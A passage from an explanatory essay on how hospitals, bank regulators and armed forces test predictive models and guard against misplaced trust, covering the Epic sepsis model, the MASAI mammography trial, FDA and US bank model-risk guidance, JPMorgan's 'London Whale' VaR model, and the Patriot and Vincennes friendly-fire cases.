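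Evidence from other hospitals supports Michigan's result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the model and reports an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in the hospitals that needed it most, where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

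### How the model spread first

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time Wong and colleagues published their results. Its supplier also provided the record system in 56% of American hospitals and health systems, so many could adopt the model without looking for another supplier. They had good reason to want such a tool, since federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates and medical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis. Hospitals also commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

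A hospital manager may have been reassured by how many other hospitals used the model. But if those hospitals had all relied on Epic's figures, counting them as separate endorsements would be correlation neglect.

Wong and colleagues could test the model despite its secrecy because they only needed to compare its scores with the patients' records. Any hospital with enough patients and a few capable analysts could have done the same. The secrecy did make it harder to see why the model failed.

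### The second version and silent trials

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To make the comparison fair, they found the threshold at which each version caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system. The table gives the results for the second version.

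| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But each hospital still needs its own test, because a threshold that works at one may not work at another. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

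Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases meant catching only about 42% of all cases.

The figures also count each patient once. A patient counted as caught if any score before the onset of sepsis reached the threshold, even days earlier. When the researchers instead checked whether sepsis followed each score within 12 hours, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports an AUC of 0.86 when counting by patient and 0.62 when counting by score. Counting by patient is relevant to a hospital that wants a list of people to watch closely, while counting by score is a better guide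 to what a nurse will experience if she is expected to act on every alert immediately.

Staff were already responding to the second version's alerts during the study, which could have made that version look more accurate than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert could lead a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, and the alert would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues call this possible confirmation bias in the outcome labels. They found it reassuring that sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived, but alerts could have changed which patients had tests without changing the total. Nobody saw the first version's scores during the study, so any such effect would also have made the second version look better by comparison.

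A silent trial avoids this problem because outputs that nobody sees cannot influence tests or treatment. It can also expose faults that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model hours after its time stamp. Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. A silent trial is therefore easiest to run before a hospital adopts its first model.

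But running a model silently doesn't fix the problem of selective labels. In the 2026 study, patients whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated would have counted as sepsis-free even if both versions had run silently.

### What staff do with an accurate model

An accurate model can make no difference to patients. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a neural network that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it recognised more arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster, though more of its alarms were false. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not.

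The dispatchers seem to have ignored many correct alerts. Hildt suggests that they may have had too little training, distrusted a system that gave no reasons, or worried about sending ambulances to false alarms, but no one has studied why. Validating the system on recorded calls would not have revealed the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar result from a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

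### Mammography and the MASAI trial

In Sweden, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested radiologists and an AI system together on a much larger scale. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each one from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. This method cut the number of readings by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader.

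A single radiologist, perhaps reassured by a low score, might miss cancers that a second would have caught. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are good ground truth because their discovery doesn't depend on the program or the radiologist who missed them.

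Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). That is the best estimate, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

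Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Some might never have harmed the woman. Finding these, known as overdiagnosis, would raise sensitivity without benefiting anyone.

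The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Trials of AI in colonoscopy have a similar limitation. In one, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths from 40.4% to 54.8%, but the researchers did not measure whether fewer patients developed bowel cancer or died of it.

MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a high AUC, because it tested the whole process from mammogram to diagnosis. Some radiologists may have accepted wrong scores, as the readers in the earlier mammogram experiment accepted wrong suggestions. If so, the harm was too small to raise interval cancers by 20%. But the trial can't show how often this happened or how much the radiologists improved on the program's judgement. Its result applies to this version of the program, used in this way. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes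 MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results.

### The order of reading

Radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's score and marks while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, read without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set level, the mammogram went to a conference of readers even if neither radiologist had flagged it. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that one radiologist plus the AI did about as well as two radiologists.

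Many screening programmes already ask two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. If the second knew the first one's opinion, she might go along with it, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right. The same is true when one of the readers is a computer program. Independent readers can still make the same mistake, since both depend on the same image.

Recording a radiologist's first reading, before she sees the program's output, also shows whether the output helps. Suppose she changes 40 readings after seeing it, and later diagnoses show that 30 of the changes were right and 10 were wrong. The hospital then knows that the program helped her on balance, and it can study the 10 wrong changes to learn when the program misleads her.

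In principle, a clinic could have radiologists read mammograms before seeing the AI's output and still save some time. One radiologist would read each mammogram without the AI's score. The clinic would then use the score to decide whether a second radiologist should read it, and would show the program's marks only after the first reading. MASAI did not test this arrangement, and radiologists might find fewer cancers without the marks to guide their first look.

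There is little direct evidence that answering before seeing the AI's answer improves final decisions. Participants in several of the earlier experiments did this and still gave up correct judgements. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians form a hypothesis before consulting a system, but says this needs testing. In Leroy, Lee and colleagues' *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians saw the AI's suggestion before making a decision, and trainees were never right when it was wrong. But going by the percentages, the AI was wrong in only four of the trainees' decisions, and no group gave its own answer first.

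### When patients or software change

A model that passed testing can become unreliable later. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of the sepsis model in the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

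The number of alerts is easy to monitor because counting them doesn't require knowing which were correct, but it doesn't measure whether the model has become less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified. To monitor accuracy, a hospital needs patient outcomes, and by the time it has them, its staff are already acting on the model's predictions, which can make those predictions self-fulfilling. Wong and colleagues say in their 2026 study that this problem has no standard solution.

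The software changes too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara that MASAI tested with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that screening had missed. These results suggest that the update did no harm, but they come from old mammograms. Radiologists may respond differently to a version that gives different scores, and another large randomised trial would take years.

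### What the FDA asks of clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. A law of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

- the software does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
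- it supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations;
- it lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaces one that the agency issued three weeks earlier. As guidance, it does not itself bind companies. A program that reads mammograms fails the first criterion and remains a device no matter how clear its explanations are. Under the guidance, a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is also a device. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts sepsis a few hours ahead would probably be one too.

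The FDA has relaxed its position on automation bias in software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 it argued that people are more likely to defer to such software than to software that lists options, so a single specific output failed the third criterion for exemption from the device rules. The law firm Sidley objected in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that listing unlikely options could do more harm than good when one diagnosis is by far the most probable. Under its January 2026 policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

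The FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion instead. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency holds that a clinician may be unable to independently review the basis for a recommendation if the decision is urgent, but has not said which decisions are urgent enough. According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers, the information the FDA wants clinicians to receive includes which data the developers used, how the software performed in validation, its known limitations, and any missing or unusual inputs for the patient.

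This is an improvement, because a doctor's ability to check an answer matters more than how many answers she sees. But the criterion works best for software whose reasoning she could reproduce, such as a program that applies a published guideline on antibiotics. If the software is a learned model with hundreds of inputs, she can learn from a summary of its validation how often it is right, but not whether it is right about this patient. Heat maps meant to help with individual cases gave the hospital clinicians in Jabbour's experiment little help. The criterion also depends on the maker's intent, so software can meet it even if busy doctors never review anything.

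Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) make a similar complaint about Britain in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, arguing that evaluations there check accuracy and data quality much more than whether clinicians can question an output or explain it to a patient it has harmed. They illustrate this with a hypothetical patient whose heart medicine keeps her pulse low, so a sepsis model rates her as low-risk. Her doctors cannot find out why, because the seller won't disclose how the model weighs its inputs. The case is plausible, but it doesn't show how often such harm occurs or whether an interpretable model would have prevented it.

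### Reporting standards

Journals and researchers have also agreed on what a study of a medical model should report. *TRIPOD+AI* (2024), by Gary Collins and colleagues, is a checklist for studies that build or validate prediction models. Under it, researchers should report where the patients came from, how they defined the outcome, and whether they withheld information that could sway the people assessing it. They should also report how they handled missing data, how well the model performed, and whether its performance differed between groups of patients. Wong and colleagues followed the checklist in their 2026 study. They reported how many sepsis cases they left out, so readers can work out that the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

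*DECIDE-AI* (2022), by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues, sets out what researchers should report about the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system to care for patients. This includes who the users were, how they learned to use the system, and how it fitted into their work. Researchers should also report how often users agreed with the system, when they overrode it or changed their minds because of it, what errors occurred, and whether anyone altered the software during the study. Readers need these details to look for automation bias or ignored alerts.

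Neither standard sets a minimum accuracy for models. Both apply only to people who publish studies, so a hospital that publishes nothing can use a model it has never tested without violating either standard.

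## How do banks test and challenge their models?

American bank regulators have published guidance on testing models since at least 2000, and their examiners can ask to see the test results even if a bank doesn't publish them. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value investments and to estimate how much they could lose. The people who use them often have a stake in the result. Unlike a doctor, who gains nothing from a low pneumonia score, a trader can place larger bets when the model's risk estimate is low.

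### What validators do

The most detailed American account of validation is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Regulators replaced it in April 2026 but kept its three parts of validation. Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely each borrower is to default (fail to repay).

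To assess *conceptual soundness*, validators examine the model's data, assumptions and choice of variables. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. A model built only on data from years when house prices rose could fail this review even if all its forecasts have been right so far.

*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's forecasts with what happened. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses a period the developers did not use to build the model.

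*Ongoing monitoring* takes place while the bank is using the model. Validators check that the data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also track overrides, cases in which staff ignored or changed the model's output. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

Monitoring includes benchmarking, which compares the model with another one. The regulators warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". For example, if both models were trained on the same loans, treating their agreement as independent confirmation would be correlation neglect.

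None of this helps unless someone can act on the findings. The regulators therefore asked for *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. In the 2011 guidance it depends on three things:

- incentives, which are stronger when the challengers did not build the model and their pay does not depend on approving it;
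- competence, including technical skill and knowledge of the business;
- influence, meaning the authority and standing to make others act.

Influence is the easiest of these to check from records, because a bank can count how often its validators have got a model changed. If they have approved every model without changes, the models may all have been good, but the validators have not shown that they could stop a bad one.

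The regulators did not expect users alone to provide this challenge. Users are less likely to question an output that benefits them, and may believe a model is safe only because decisions based on it have gone well. Their failure to question favorable outputs looks like confirmation bias, but self-interest could cause it without any mistaken belief.

### Loans the bank never made

Outcomes analysis is hard for lenders because they can observe repayment only on the loans they granted, a problem called selective labels. Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply for loans, and loan officers accept only the 200 who mention healthy savings, which the application form does not record. Of those 200, 10 (5%) default. Of the 800 rejected applicants, 160 (20%) would have defaulted.

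A model trained on the accepted loans will predict a 5% default rate for everyone with an irregular income. If the bank then replaces its officers with the model and lends to all 1,000 applicants, 170 will default, more than three times the 50 predicted.

Lenders try to correct for this with *reject inference*, a set of methods for estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. One method gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected ones. It would fail here because the two groups look identical on the form. Another fills in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions, then retrains the model on them. This would produce 5% again, much as Roxanne's gas gauge confirmed its own readings. Some lenders guess a multiplier, assuming, for example, that rejected applicants are twice as risky as accepted ones.

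In their 1993 paper "Can Reject Inference Ever Work?", the statisticians David Hand and William Henley concluded that reject inference needs either extra information about the rejected applicants or assumptions that the lender cannot test on its own data. Credit bureaus can supply some of that information if a rejected applicant borrowed elsewhere. The lender can also grant loans to a random sample of people it would normally reject. If it lent to 100 of the 800, about 20 would default, far more than the 5 expected if the true rate were 5%. The bank would lose money on some of those loans, but it could limit its losses by keeping the loans small.

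### Counting the days when losses exceed the estimate

Trading models are easier to test because the bank learns its profit or loss every day. Banks summarise trading risk with *value-at-risk* (VaR), a loss they should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. Losses above the VaR are called "exceptions", and a correct model should have 2.5 of them on average over 250 trading days, roughly a year.

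In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, turned this count into a test with three zones. If each day independently has a probability p of an exception, the probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. The table shows how often three models would land in each zone.

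| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (1% of days) | Exceeded twice as often (2%) | Exceeded three times as often (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

A correct model therefore stays in the green zone about 89% of the time, and a model whose loss estimates are exceeded twice as often as it claims stays there about 44% of the time. If a supervisor thinks a bank's model is equally likely to be either of these, a green result should raise her confidence that it is the correct one only from 50% to 67%.

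The Committee made the penalties gradual because the yellow zone can contain both good and bad models. Under the 1996 rules, the capital a bank had to hold against trading losses was at least three times its VaR. The multiplier rose with each exception in the yellow zone and reached four in the red. A bank in the yellow zone also had to show that its model was basically sound; the supervisor didn't have to prove that it wasn't. In Britain's Horizon cases, by contrast, courts presumed that the software worked unless sub-postmasters could show otherwise.

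More data would make the test more accurate. With 1,000 trading days, a supervisor could set the limit at 15 exceptions. A correct model would reach that limit about 8% of the time, and a model with twice the expected rate of exceptions would pass about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which both the bank's trades and the model are likely to change.

The count also omits the size and timing of the exceptions. Five exceptions in one week count the same as five spread over a year, although a cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly to changing markets. The 2011 guidance therefore recommended looking for clusters and checking losses against other percentiles.

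### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, then the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, in effect bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The traders worked in the London branch of the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which managed about $350 billion in deposits. The press called the episode the "London Whale" because their positions were so large, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

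The trades began in late 2011, after senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, describes what followed in a letter to regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013). The traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, asked for a way to avoid a "fire sale". Instead of selling, the traders bought new positions they expected to offset the old ones, and between January and March the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

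In January the CIO's VaR exceeded its limit and helped push the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank's limit while the CIO waited for approval of a new VaR model. Once the CIO began using the new model, its reported risk fell by about half and the breach ended. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* gives the CIO's first-quarter VaR as $67 million under the new model. The bank later recalculated it with the old model and got $129 million.

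JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the developer of this model had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. The bank's Model Review Group, whose job was to challenge new models, required only limited back-testing. It did not compare the new model's results with the old model's, because it expected a more sophisticated model to be more accurate. The task force also found some evidence that the group hurried its review because the CIO was over its limit.

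Staff ran the model by copying figures from one spreadsheet to another. The group noted that this was "error prone" but approved the model on the understanding that the CIO would automate the process, which never happened. One formula was also wrong. It measured how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so a rise from 4 to 6 counted as 20% instead of 40%. The task force thought that this mistake had probably halved the volatility in the calculation and so lowered the VaR.

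The Basel test would have been too slow to catch the problem, because the bank abandoned the model in May after little more than three months. Comparing the two models would have revealed the gap immediately and given the reviewers a reason to look for the cause before approving the new one, though it would not have shown which model was wrong. The 2011 guidance, nine months old by then, already advised banks to test an adjusted model and the original against the same outcomes.

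### The warning that a risk manager called garbage

Another of the bank's models, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, did show the growing danger. It estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a year of severe market stress, with 99% confidence. At the end of February its estimate for the CIO was $6.3 billion, up more than 300% in under seven weeks. A senior CIO risk manager called the result "garbage". The head of the office that built the model replied that the increase came from $33 billion of new credit derivatives. The traders kept buying until Drew stopped them on 23 March. Levin argues that heeding the warning would have prevented the very large trades in the second half of that month.

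Levin also goes too far in treating the closeness of $6.3 billion to the final loss as proof that the model was accurate. The figure was a limit that losses should exceed in only about one stressed year in 100, not a forecast. The loss came in fairly calm credit markets, after the traders had added still more positions. If anything, such a large loss in a calm year suggests that the estimate was too low. The estimate's sudden rise was still a good reason to investigate, and the head of the model's office had offered an explanation that the CIO could have checked against its own trade records.

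The people who might have insisted on an investigation were poorly placed to do so. The task force found that the CIO's risk committee seldom met, that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and that a new chief risk officer was still learning the job. JPMorgan Chase had already conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation of problems were poor.

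A senior JPMorgan executive led the task force, so it was hardly impartial. Fortune (2013) criticized it for putting much of the blame on junior staff and people who had already left, and quoted a critic who thought a bank would choose such a review only to avoid damaging findings. The task force's account of the VaR model is still credible, because it reflects badly on the bank and the Senate investigators' separate inquiry supports its main points.

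### Bias or incentives?

CIO staff received two surprising numbers within about a month. They accepted a halving of VaR from a new and barely tested model, but one of their senior risk managers dismissed a sharp rise in the other measure. People with confirmation bias often behave this way, as the students did in Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiment on the death penalty. The task force reported that some of the staff thought the old VaR model overstated their risk, so their belief seems to have been sincere.

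But incentives are enough to explain the same behaviour. A lower VaR ended an embarrassing breach and allowed more trading, while a higher risk measure meant the bank had to hold more capital. Someone who privately feared large losses would have had the same reasons to welcome the lower VaR and dispute the higher risk measure. Some of the conduct was also dishonest. The bank later concluded that the traders had overvalued their positions, and it added $660 million to the portfolio's first-quarter losses. The Senate investigators found that staff had also manipulated risk models to understate risk.

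To separate the two explanations, we would need an instance where the staff's beliefs conflicted with their interests, and the published record does not contain one. The case is therefore good evidence that the scrutiny was one-sided, but weak evidence that confirmation bias was the cause.

The Model Review Group, which was responsible for checking the bank's models, made a different mistake, one close to trusting the system. Its members expected the model to be accurate because it was sophisticated, so they did not make the comparison that could have shown otherwise. They had less to gain than the traders, although they were under pressure to hurry.

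The Senate investigators recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's estimate of its risk. This rule would work whatever the cause. It would sometimes delay a model that really is better, but it would add scrutiny where users have the least reason to check the model themselves.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same text.

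| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | Assets of $1 billion or more, in the version the FDIC adopted in 2017 | Assets over $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules are excluded |
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about change |
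| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Left open; the quality of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| How often banks review models | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, with other controls in place | Also for an urgent business need, with attention to the model's limits and suitable controls |

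Challengers still need to be independent, but the new guidance gives less advice on how to achieve this. It mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but no longer discusses how to pay validators or calls for banks to give them explicit authority to challenge developers. It also drops the warnings that users' challenges can be one-sided and that a rival model can give false comfort. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that detailed passages on VaR back-testing and overrides have been removed. The capital rules on back-testing are separate from this guidance.

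Some of the changes would matter in a case like JPMorgan's. The new definition still covers VaR models, and the bank would still be large enough for the guidance to apply. But a trading desk that had broken its risk limit would surely say it had an urgent business need for a new model. Horizon would probably fall outside the definition because it is conventional accounting software.

The new guidance also states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

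### AI that the guidance leaves out

The 2026 guidance still covers machine-learning models that score loan applicants, but a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. Regulators excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. They expect banks to govern these systems through their general risk management. The OCC also announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

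On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners, issued as Bulletin 2026-54. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term the federal government adopted in October. Examiners are to consider 16 topics, including permitted uses, testing, human control and independent challenge. Controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. For instance, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

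Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes an illustrative four-tier scale, with real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. Another factor in the scale is whether the bank can trace an output to reasons that satisfy its legal duties, such as telling rejected applicants why they were turned down.

According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough for a system that can answer the same question differently each time, or whose supplier can change it. The OCC also asks whether the people overseeing a high-stakes system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank could test this by planting errors for them to catch, as airports plant fake threats to test baggage screeners.

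The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and they don't have to use it to assess themselves. According to the National Law Review, it is meant for examiners of national banks, federal savings associations and federal branches of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC supervise many other banks.

### Is a lighter approach better?

Britain has kept more specific expectations. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published five principles for managing model risk in its 2023 statement SS1/23. They cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. The statement has applied since May 2024 to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models.

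Under SS1/23, validators should challenge models independently and continually, and a named senior manager should have overall responsibility for managing the bank's model risk. Banks should also consider applying the relevant principles to important calculations that follow fixed rules, which the American definition of a model mostly excludes. The principles also cover AI models.

The OCC (2026) presents the American revision as a way to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on the greatest risks. Orrick reports complaints that examiners had applied the old guidance more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at small banks. The OCC (2025) had already told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year. A good argument for this flexibility is that validators who spend weeks rechecking a harmless model have less time for a dangerous one.

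*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, accepts part of this case. It argues that regulators were right to stop applying rules designed for statistical models to large language models, but wrong not to replace them. Banks would still have to satisfy examiners that their AI was safe, without knowing what would be enough. The OCC's November framework, published after the article, answers part of the complaint but sets no standard that banks must meet.

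A stronger objection is that the 2026 guidance gives less advice on how to create an independent reviewer. JPMorgan's traders and its reviewers both needed someone outside the business with the time and authority to refuse. But the case also supports the other side, because JPMorgan had the detailed 2011 guidance and a model review group, and neither stopped the new model. Detailed advice did little good when the bank could skip the most informative test without anyone outside noticing.

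No study has compared how well banks catch bad models under the two approaches. Regulators could begin to do so by collecting three figures from each bank: how many models its validators rejected or had changed, how many it used before validation, and how many later failed their back-tests. Comparing these figures for American and British banks might then help regulators judge the effects of the two countries' rules, although the banks also differ in many other ways.

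## How do armed forces guard against misplaced trust in their systems?

An air defence crew may serve for years without facing a real attack, and then have less than five minutes to decide whether an aircraft is an enemy, a friend or an airliner. The crew therefore rarely gets to check its system against a real attack, whereas a bank finds out every evening whether its trading model underestimated the day's losses. Two well-documented American failures show that a crew can err either by going along with a system that is wrong or by overlooking correct data.

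### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls in the Patriot missile system. The electronic signals that identify aircraft as friendly worked very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other units, so crews could not easily compare their radar data with that of others. The system also ran largely automatically, and its operators were "trained to trust the system's software".

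The Board thought this design was right for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine of them, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. They mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but the US Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft. As with Horizon's false shortfalls, even a very rare error can cause a large share of the alarms if real threats are rare too.

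*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how the crews came to rely on it so heavily. The designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is much less to confuse with a target. When Patriot entered service, the Army told crews not to use that mode, but they switched it on during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step. The Army was delighted with Patriot after the war, then shortened training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives another cause, which is that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and their skill at keeping track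 of everything else in the sky had deteriorated.

The F/A-18 was shot down even though commanders had kept the launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once. The missile flew towards the false track, and its seeker locked onto the F/A-18. Hawley believes the officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot it under pressure, which is a different error from believing the system's output.

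Hawley is not a neutral witness, because the Army ignored a 1992 paper in which he warned it about automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board, which had access to classified evidence, also blamed the automatic protocol and the training.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The ship shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

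The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Investigators could compare the data on its tapes with what the crew believed. The table draws on the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | Ship's recorded data | What members of the crew reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
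| Altitude around missile launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Mode II as well, which suggested an Iranian F-14 fighter |

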